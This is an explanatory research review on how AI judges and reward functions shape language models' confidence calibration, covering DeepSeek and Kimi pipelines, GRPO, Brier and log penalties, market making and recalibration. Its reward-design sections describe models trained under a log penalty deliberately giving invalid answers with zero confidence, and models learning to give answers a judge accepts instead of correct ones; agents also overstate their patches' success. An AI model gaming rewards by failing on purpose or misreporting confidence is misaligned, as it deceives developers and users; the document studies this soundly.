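For essays, advice and research reports, which don't have a right answer as proofs do, developers have moved toward judges that write out an evaluation against a rubric. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that, for tasks that are hard to verify, replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative judge that follows a rubric. The model in training serves as its own judge. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train the model as a judge, and credits the combination with "highly robust scoring" from few human annotations.

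This design has mixed effects on doubt. In a conventional reward model trained on comparisons, the gap between the scores for two answers can be converted into the probability that people prefer the first. A judge that reasons before grading may have the problem Anthropic met in 2022, when the reasoning already determined the answer. But a model that judges itself has much of the same knowledge in both roles, so the judge is less likely to know things the learner doesn't, or the reverse. It will also tend to miss the same errors in both roles, and its confidence in a wrong answer can then be mistaken for confirmation.

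In the last stage of its pipeline, DeepSeek trains a single final model from more than ten specialist models, each trained for a field such as mathematics or programming. The final model learns to match the specialists' full probabilities for every possible next word fragment, because DeepSeek found that estimates needing less computation made training unstable. But if a specialist has learned from verdicts to state an answer as certain when it has a 60% chance of being right, it will assign high probability to the confident wording, and the final model will learn to do the same.

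Moonshot, another Chinese company, relies on comparisons. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) summarizes the judges in Moonshot's two main reports. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model critiques its own answers using rubrics and pairwise comparisons. In *Kimi K3* (July 2026), the judge is an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of binary comparisons.

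A tournament shows which answer won but may not show how narrowly. Suppose eight answers enter a knockout, and the judge prefers the best one with probability 0.55 in each comparison. The best answer wins the tournament 17% of the time, not much more than the 12.5% expected from a random draw. If the judge prefers it with probability 0.99, it wins 97% of the time. Both tournaments produce one winner and the same kind of ranking. Comparing every pair of answers several times would reveal the difference, because the narrow favorite would win only slightly more than half its comparisons, but this takes many more judgments.

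The learning algorithm can remove the margin even when the judge reports it. DeepSeek trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers get 0.51 and half get 0.50, the results are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who use a judge's calibrated probability as the reward, leave out the division so that small differences stay small.

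Two other judges also differ in how much doubt their instructions permit. The judge in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has to select a fixed number of winners and may not explain its choice, so it can't indicate that two reports are equally good. The judge in *MatrixReward* (2026) compares answers on one criterion at a time and may declare a tie, which gives each answer half a point. If the developers run a comparison with the answers in both orders, they average the results.

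An easy way to expose a judge's doubt is to have it compare the same two results in both orders. *CodeHOI* (2026) had four current models each compare 120 pairs of computer-generated results this way. Depending on the judge, between 11.7% and 20% of the preferences changed with the order. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 24 of the 120 pairs. A judge whose preference depends on the order has no firm reason to prefer either result, but a comparison in only one order would still produce a winner with no sign of doubt. A judge that picks the same winner both times may also be unsure.

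Direct scores are not necessarily more informative than comparisons. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained on a judge's rubric scores. In a preliminary test without a reference report to compare against, about half of the responses scored close to 1. *QUEST* calls this poor score calibration, meaning that the scores drifted upward and bunched together. A reference report reduces the bunching, but it doesn't show whether a response scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being good.

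Agnihotri and Kapoor write that none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 states whether its judge's scores are calibrated. They work for a company with a competing judge, so they have an interest in pointing this out. They also note that the Kimi K2 report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that these companies and the developers of two other Chinese model families, GLM-5 and Qwen3, used rubric-like criteria in training, but it notes that developers often document such practices only in part. The developers may therefore have tested calibration without disclosing it.

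### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Outsiders can test the same models as judges, but not inside the companies' training pipelines. In July 2026, *AdvancedMathBench* tested them on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had examined step by step. Another model compared each judge's reasons with the experts' analysis, a task on which it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The last column of the table estimates the share of correct rejections that rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. It is the drop in the score for flawed proofs divided by the rate of correct rejections.

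| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for good reasons | Correct rejections with faulty reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

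Across the eleven judges tested, about one in five correct rejections had faulty reasons. A judge is right by accident if it objects to a harmless step in a proof and misses the fatal one. A reward based only on the verdict reinforces that objection as strongly as a sound one, so the judge may become more confident in a kind of objection that will fail on the next proof.

Rewarding good reasons also improved the verdicts. The researchers trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and the quality of its reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of the flawed proofs in the test set, and the second rejected 72.1%. This supports DeepSeek's decision to use a meta-verifier, even though multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's grade leaves a verifier little room to express suspicion when it can't name a flaw. Checking reasons is less informative when a judge accepts a proof,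 because a judge that finds no error makes no specific claim that an expert could refute.

The judges also differ greatly in strictness, so the same verdict justifies different levels of confidence depending on which judge gave it. If half of a set of proofs are valid and the rates in the table apply, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepts has a 75% chance of being valid, compared with 61% for one that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts. But a proof that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects has a 91% chance of being flawed, compared with 78% for one that GPT-5.5 rejects.

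## Do models trained on right-or-wrong rewards become overconfident?

AI graders make mistakes, so when a model trained on their grades is overconfident, it is hard to tell whether those mistakes or the form of the reward caused the overconfidence. Researchers can study the effect of the reward alone by using questions with known answers. For many problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

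### What a reward of 1 or 0 leaves out

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns a reward of 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. If the model also states its confidence, the reward for the same guess doesn't change whether it says 20% or 100%.

The rewards contain the information needed for calibration, since about 80% of such guesses earn 0. But a model trained only to earn the reward, like the debate solver trained on a share of votes, only has to find the answer most likely to earn it.

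Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this incentive helps explain hallucination, in which language models confidently state falsehoods. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rule that Kalai's group proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This teaches a model when to answer, but the decision to answer is still binary, so it doesn't distinguish a credence of 0.76 from one of 0.99.

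### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence q with each answer and trained it on

reward = s − (q − s)²,

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at a confidence of 0.2. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 at 0.2.

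The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer from memory or guess. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 math problems. They also tested the HotpotQA models on six sets of questions they had not been trained on, from trivia to graduate-level science.

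| | Before training | Reward of 1 or 0 | With the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error (ECE) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, ECE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The penalty barely lowered accuracy and removed most of the calibration error on the trained tasks. Plain rewards reduced that error too, but only because the model got more answers right. It still stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 nearly every time, and it was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration error grew. On one of these, a test of common sense, the model looked well calibrated because it happened to get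 about 90% of the answers right.

The increase in error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46 may partly reflect how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The model trained on plain rewards had never practiced stating its confidence, and they normally asked it for a number after its answer. When they had it analyze its uncertainty first, its error was 0.39, about the same as before training. For two other small models, OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B, error on unfamiliar tasks also barely changed after training on plain rewards. These rewards therefore seem to preserve existing overconfidence more than they add to it.

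The model trained with the penalty still had an error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on unfamiliar tasks when it wrote no analysis of its uncertainty, so better prompting does not explain the penalty's much larger effect. But an error of 0.21 or 0.26 is still large, which means that calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to other kinds.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward that gives half a point for abstaining, but it reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.31. They explain that this reward teaches the model whether its confidence is above the threshold, but not how far above.

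### Why the size of the penalty matters

A penalty for poor calibration could backfire. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, so training might favor that over an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues prove that it doesn't under their reward. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, because the Brier score is proper. The average reward is then

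p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward, p², increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer with some chance of being right.

The proof fails for log loss, although log loss is also a proper scoring rule. With the log penalty, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), so an honest answer (q = p) earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. The table compares three rewards, all of which give 0 to a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

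| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Brier penalty doubled | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the log penalty, a model gets more reward by failing on purpose than by trying whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. This happens because the log penalty has no upper limit, so the penalty for a right answer given with confidence near 0 is larger than the one point for being right. With any bounded proper scoring rule, a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive.

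To test this, Damani and colleagues gave models up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked them to predict the next draw. The model trained with the log penalty gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. Its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. But the log penalty did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate failure.

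Tan and colleagues did find overconfidence in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, on a similar version of HotpotQA. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

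As the theory predicts, the doubled penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions, where an honest attempt is most likely to earn a negative reward. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of harder mathematics problems, both the doubled penalty and the log penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero. They had little effect on the original HotpotQA, where every question comes with the paragraphs it needs. A developer who checked only calibration would miss the drop in accuracy, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 adds no calibration error.

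Tan and colleagues also work out exactly which rewards can't be gamed in this way. The reward must be proper. It must not decrease as confidence in a right answer rises, or increase as confidence in a wrong answer rises. At a confidence near 0, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. The doubled Brier penalty fails this last condition, because at a confidence of 0 a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

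Averaging the threshold rule from Kalai's group over all thresholds t, with weight 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The Brier penalty therefore trains a model to decide well at every threshold, with more emphasis on low ones, rather than only at the single threshold an exam might set.

A safe reward can still leave a bias in practice. The Brier penalty is the same whether a stated confidence is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, but other safe rewards penalize one error more than the other. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on rewards that penalized overconfidence more lightly ended up more overconfident, even though honesty was optimal under every reward.

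### How a learning algorithm can undo an honest reward

Even with the right reward, a model can become miscalibrated if the learning algorithm distorts that reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this on events that depend partly on chance. Their models stated the probability of a yes and earned the logarithm of the probability they had given to the single observed outcome. Because the models gave no separate answer, they could not exploit the reward by answering wrongly, so this proper reward should have produced calibrated probabilities.

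The researchers compared GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek uses, with two alternatives. All three raise the probability of responses that receive a higher reward than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the expected reward with a separate model, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses to the same question. Only GRPO also divides the difference between the actual and expected reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question.

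| Algorithm | ECE on simulated data | ECE on gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The simulated questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes outcomes. GRPO pushed the stated probability to 0.99 in every category with a true rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 in every category with a rate below it. In the gene experiments, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Accuracy was almost identical for all the algorithms, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

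The overconfidence comes from dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose a yes has a true probability of 0.8 and the model's predictions cluster around 0.8. Raising a prediction slightly increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the outcome is yes, and decreases it at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5 if the outcome is no. Yes outcomes are four times as common, so the two effects cancel: 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. But the rewards within a group also vary about four times as much after a no as after a yes. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the two effects equally strong, which leaves a net push of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 toward higher predictions. The push disappears only if yes and no are equally likely.

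This result is a warning to developers who add a confidence penalty to an existing GRPO pipeline. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division, so their good results don't show that the penalty would work with it. The result doesn't explain overconfidence under a plain reward of 1 or 0, which ignores any stated probability.

### A claimed proof that right-or-wrong labels cannot teach calibration

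Nair and Sinaga (2025), in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, claim that no algorithm can learn good confidence estimates from right-or-wrong labels alone. They argue that if the true probabilities take more than two values, no model trained on such labels can have both a calibration error below 0.1 and confidences with a standard deviation above 0.15.

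One of their arguments is that a label contains at most one bit, while distinguishing eight levels of confidence takes three. But a model can pool the labels of many similar questions, just as we can estimate a bent coin's bias from many tosses, and a thousand labels can contain up to a thousand bits.

Their other argument considers only correct answers. Each one pulls the stated confidence toward 1 in the same way, so, they argue, all correct answers should end up with the same confidence. But wrong answers pull the confidence down. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind and states a confidence of c. The right answers pull c up in proportion to 0.6(1 − c), and the wrong ones pull it down in proportion to 0.4c, so the two balance at c = 0.6. If the model is right on 90% of another kind of question, they balance at 0.9. The model can learn both values as long as it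 can tell the two kinds apart.

The experiment with 20 categories is a counterexample. Each question had a single yes-or-no outcome and the true rates were spread between 0 and 1, yet three of the four algorithms reached an error of 0.005 or less. Nair and Sinaga themselves prove that the Brier score is lowest when a model outputs the true probability. On their simulated medical data, an ordinary model trained on right-or-wrong labels passed both tests, with an error of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202.

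They also report that every training method failed on three sets of images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the models were right more than 99% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model with 99% accuracy can't have a standard deviation above 0.10, so failing this test is weak evidence about what a model can learn.

Their argument about correct answers would hold if similar questions never got mixed labels. This happens when a judge with a fixed threshold says yes to every claim of a given kind, so there are no negative labels to lower the model's confidence.

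### How overconfident models were in 2026

Measurements of commercial models show how much overconfidence remains after training, but they don't isolate the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, because developers combine many kinds of training. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people.

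In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a given margin. The researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. When the margin was one year, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Developers usually train reasoning models extensively on right-or-wrong rewards, so such training doesn't prevent good calibration when a model can work out the probability.

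Agents that carry out long tasks did much worse. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models write patches for 100 difficult software problems. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
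| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. A simple correction fitted to known results gave an error of just 0.01. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. When the three models predicted success or failure before any work began, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

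An agent's confidence can still be useful for ranking its results. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open models as they searched the web for answers to hard questions. At the end of a search, a successful attempt had a higher stated confidence than a failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through, the figure was at most 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agents often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier confidence referred to one they had abandoned. The study did not test whether 80% confidence means an 80% chance of success.

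The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. A leading model therefore doesn't have to guess often.

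OpenAI's models had improved sharply before that. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm revised the questions in October, so the later 59% doesn't show that the problem got worse.

These rates don't measure calibration. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly. Another answers 40 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and declines the other 57. The first model has a hallucination rate of 100% and the second 5%, although the answers they give are right 90% and 93% of the time, respectively. The rate also leaves out any confidence a model states with its guess.

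The way tests score guesses affects what developers have reason to train for. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more right guess would raise its index score as much as a wrong one would lower it, so guessing raises its expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If the index counted only accuracy, any guess with some chance of being right would raise the expected score.

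### When a judge replaces the answer key

The calibration results of Damani and colleagues depend on an answer key, but their proof works for any yes-or-no signal, including a fallible judge's verdict. With such a judge, expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer the judge is most likely to accept and states the probability of acceptance as its confidence.

Suppose a model can give answer A, which has a 60% chance of being right and a 60% chance of being accepted by the judge, or answer B, which has a 40% chance of being right and a 90% chance of being accepted. The expected reward is 0.6² = 0.36 for A and 0.9² = 0.81 for B, so the model learns to give B with a confidence of 0.9. The confidence penalty works as designed, because the model's confidence matches B's chance of being accepted, but that confidence is 50 percentage points higher than B's chance of being right.

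Even an answer key is a simple judge. For HotpotQA, a program compared the text of the model's answer with that of the correct one, so it could reject "USA" when the key had "United States". A model trained this way learns how likely its answer is to match the key. Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the checking program could make training unstable. Tan and colleagues also warn that grading mistakes may affect a model's confidence.

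Some training methods already train models to predict a judge's assessment. DeepSeek's proof generator earns part of its reward by predicting its verifier's grade, although the penalty is the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of a longer answer and receives a log-loss reward based on whether the sentence is judged factually correct. If the judge accepts a false sentence, a model that rightly gave it a low confidence earns less than one that was sure of it.

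## Which training targets let uncertainty survive?

A model trained to predict a judge's verdicts learns how often the judge says yes, even under a proper scoring rule. Developers can preserve the judge's doubt only by changing what the judge reports, correcting those reports afterward, or no longer requiring a verdict on claims the judge can't decide.

### Passing the credence itself

The simplest fix is to train the model on the judge's credence, so that a credence of 0.6 gives a target of 0.6. The result is only as good as that credence, so two proposals use the judge's credence from a later stage, when the judge knows more.

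Evan Hubinger published one of them in 2020 as *AI safety via market making*. It involves two models and a person. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. A predictor states the probability that the person will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
2. An adversary writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that probability.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its prediction. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing or the rounds run out.
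4. The person considers all the arguments and states a probability, which becomes the predictor's target for every round.

Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker who posts a price, and the adversary to a trader who profits by moving it. A price that has stopped moving should already reflect every argument the trader could make. After training, developers keep only the predictor. Nobody names a winner, so if the person's final probability is 0.6, the predictor learns to output 0.6.

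The adversary must care only about its reward in the current round. Suppose one fact would move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, and another would bring it back to 0.6. Revealing both at once moves the prediction by 0.1, but revealing them one at a time moves it by 0.3 and then by 0.2. An adversary that plans ahead would therefore release its information in pieces.

The target is also the person's belief, not the truth. Hubinger accepts that a person may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. A commenter added that the person must reach the right conclusion from the arguments, while a debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and each argument may combine only two of them. A debate can follow one disputed sum down to a single pair in about ten steps, but the person in market making would need about a thousand arguments.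 Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers for parts of the list. The person would then have to trust answers they can't check.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade on the probability of a claim until the price settles. A related design, from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, has a line of forecasters. Each one sees a private signal and all the earlier reports, and then states a probability. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last report takes the place of the true answer. If that report is r, a forecaster who moved the probability from p to q earns

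r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 should expect the last report to be 0.6 on average, because nobody can predict which way new evidence will point. For example, if the next forecaster has a signal that is right 70% of the time, that forecaster has a 54% chance of reaching 0.78 and a 46% chance of reaching 0.39, which averages 0.6. Reporting 0.6 is therefore best for a forecaster who can't influence the last report.

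But forecasters can influence the last forecaster's report, and they score higher when both reports agree on a confident probability than on an uncertain one. Starting from 0.5, a forecaster scores 0.02 if they and the last forecaster both report 0.6, and 0.64 if both report 0.99. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is still the best strategy if everyone else is honest and the last forecaster has enough independent signals to outweigh an exaggeration. By their formula, 14 signals that are each right 70% of the time are enough for a claim that starts at even odds.

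The proof assumes that the forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same probabilities and have signals that are independent given the truth. AI judges that all read the same proof don't meet the last condition. If the later judges will make a certain mistake, an earlier judge gets a higher reward by making it too.

There is little practical evidence that such markets work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes a conventional market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid out on the final prices. However, the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so their behavior isn't evidence of how people trade when they know a market will settle on its own price.

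### Randomizing the verdict

Some training pipelines accept only a 0 or a 1, but doubt can still pass through them if the verdict is partly random. Suppose a judge has a credence of c, and a computer draws a new threshold u for each claim, uniformly between 0 and 1. The verdict is yes if u is no greater than c. A uniform draw falls at or below c with probability c, so

average verdict = 1 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = c.

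This is another way to produce a sampled verdict. With a proper scoring rule and enough data, a model trained on such verdicts learns the same thing it would have learned from the credences. Each claim needs its own random threshold, because a single random threshold for a whole batch would merge credences just as a fixed one does.

Economists developed the idea to make people report honestly. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to find out how much an item is worth to someone: the person names a price, and a random draw sets the real one. Edi Karni and others later used random draws to elicit probabilities. In a version for credences, a person states q, and a computer draws u between 0 and 1. If u is at most q, the person wins a prize if the claim is true. Otherwise they win the prize with probability u. For someone whose credence is c, the chance of winning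 is

cq + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + c² − (q − c)²)/2,

which is highest when q equals c. Misstating the credence costs half of (q − c)², so the lottery gives the same incentive as the Brier score.

The drawback of random verdicts is noise. Estimating a credence of 0.6 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 verdicts (1.96² × 0.24 / 0.05²), while a judge that reports its credence gives the number directly. A model can pool verdicts on similar claims, so it needs about 370 for each kind of claim it has to distinguish rather than for each claim. Srinivasan and colleagues score forecasters against the last forecaster's probability, instead of a yes or no drawn from it, for the same reason. The draw would leave the average payment unchanged but make individual payments more variable.

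Storing the thresholds along with the verdicts recovers most of the lost precision. If the verdict is yes at a threshold of 0.597 and no at 0.602, the judge's credence lies between the two. If the credence stays steady across 370 random thresholds, the gap between the highest threshold that gets a yes and the lowest that gets a no averages about 0.005.

Random verdicts are suitable for training but not for decisions. A calibrated judge with a credence of 0.9 is right 90% of the time if it always says yes, but only 82% if it says yes at random 90% of the time. Taking the majority of several draws would reduce the noise but bring back the false confidence.

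### Reading more than the judge's top answer

Even if a judge never states a credence, developers can often estimate one from its other outputs. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost when developers don't do this. The paper tested how well Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, detects failures such as deception and prompt injection. The main measure was how often Jev scored an example with the failure above an example without it.

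When Jev could choose between "yes", "no" and "undetermined", its top answer ranked examples worse than its probability of a plain "yes" did on 28 of 30 benchmarks. The full probabilities for the three options did about as well as the probability of a plain "yes". Rounding also did harm inside a rubric, as it did in the verdict on the ten-step proof. On 9 of 10 benchmarks, rounding each answer at 0.5 before combining them ranked examples worse than the best single question did, typically by about 14 percentage points.

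A judge's probabilities can be far too extreme. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two responses, and compared its confidence with how often most human annotators agreed with its choice. They also tested a method called simulated annotators, which prompts the judge five times, each time with a few example judgments from a different person, and averages the resulting probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on two sets of comparisons, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries.

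| Source of the judge's confidence | ECE, chatbot answers | ECE, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.217 | 0.196 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| Five prompts, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Five prompts, examples from real annotators | 0.095 | 0.039 |

Most of the improvement appeared even when the labels in the examples were random. Varying the prompt therefore seems to matter more than imitating particular people, although the real examples did help.

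Prompting a judge repeatedly multiplies the computation needed. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, avoid this with a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it finishes its answer. They used the Brier score to train the probe to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the probe's error on questions with checkable answers was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence and 0.208 for agreement among ten attempts. The probe needed about a tenth of the computation of ten attempts.

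Probes need more labels than the other methods, and the datasets used here contained more than 20,000 labeled comparisons. The probes worked better than stated confidence on JudgeBench, a difficult set of comparisons they had not seen in training, but their confidence was too low on RewardBench, an easier set. For one small judge, the error on RewardBench was 0.190 with the probe and 0.007 with the judge's stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues point out that a judge that always states high confidence will look well calibrated wherever it is nearly always right.

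A panel of different judges can also provide a credence. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for keeping the less accurate judges that developers often discard. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because developers can reverse its verdicts. A weak judge's dissent can also indicate that a case is difficult. Li proves that if the judges' errors are independent and their accuracy is known, adding a judge never worsens the best achievable Brier score.

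Real judges share errors, so combining their verdicts as if they were independent can give poor probabilities. When Li did this with 38 judges on JudgeBench, the log loss was 1.224, worse than the 0.693 from saying 50% every time. The five most accurate judges scored 0.589. After Li fitted a three-number correction to labeled examples, the full panel scored 0.016, better than the five judges' 0.019.

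The corrected figures are hard to accept. A log loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the right option a probability of about 98%, but before the correction the panel chose the wrong option for 26% of the pairs. A correction that mainly rescales the scores is very unlikely to produce this improvement unless nearly all the labels were the same. The argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these numbers, but the size of the benefit remains unclear.

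### Recalibrating on true labels

Any of these credences may still be too high or too low, and a sample of true labels can correct them on average. A common correction, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b.

Since no such correction can separate claims that a threshold has merged, it helps most when the judge's original output was finely graded.

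Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a corrected credence as a training reward in November 2026. Their judge, a model with about 27 billion parameters, estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing the reference answer. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling. They advertise calibration with about a hundred labels, but for the training runs they used 1,024, all from answers by other models. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs.

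| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge trained the model about as well as the answer key did. During training, the calibrated judge's ECE on the model's answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Both judges gave average rewards below the model's true accuracy.

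The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration, because both judges received the same correction. The judges were the same size, but the ordinary one took its credence from its next-word probabilities, while the calibrated one had a component trained to state decisions as probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that the 1.3-point difference in final accuracy could be chance, since they trained with each reward only once. Their company, FuturixAI, was testing its own model. The researchers measured the calibration of the reward and not of the trained model, which may be as sure of its wrong answers as before.

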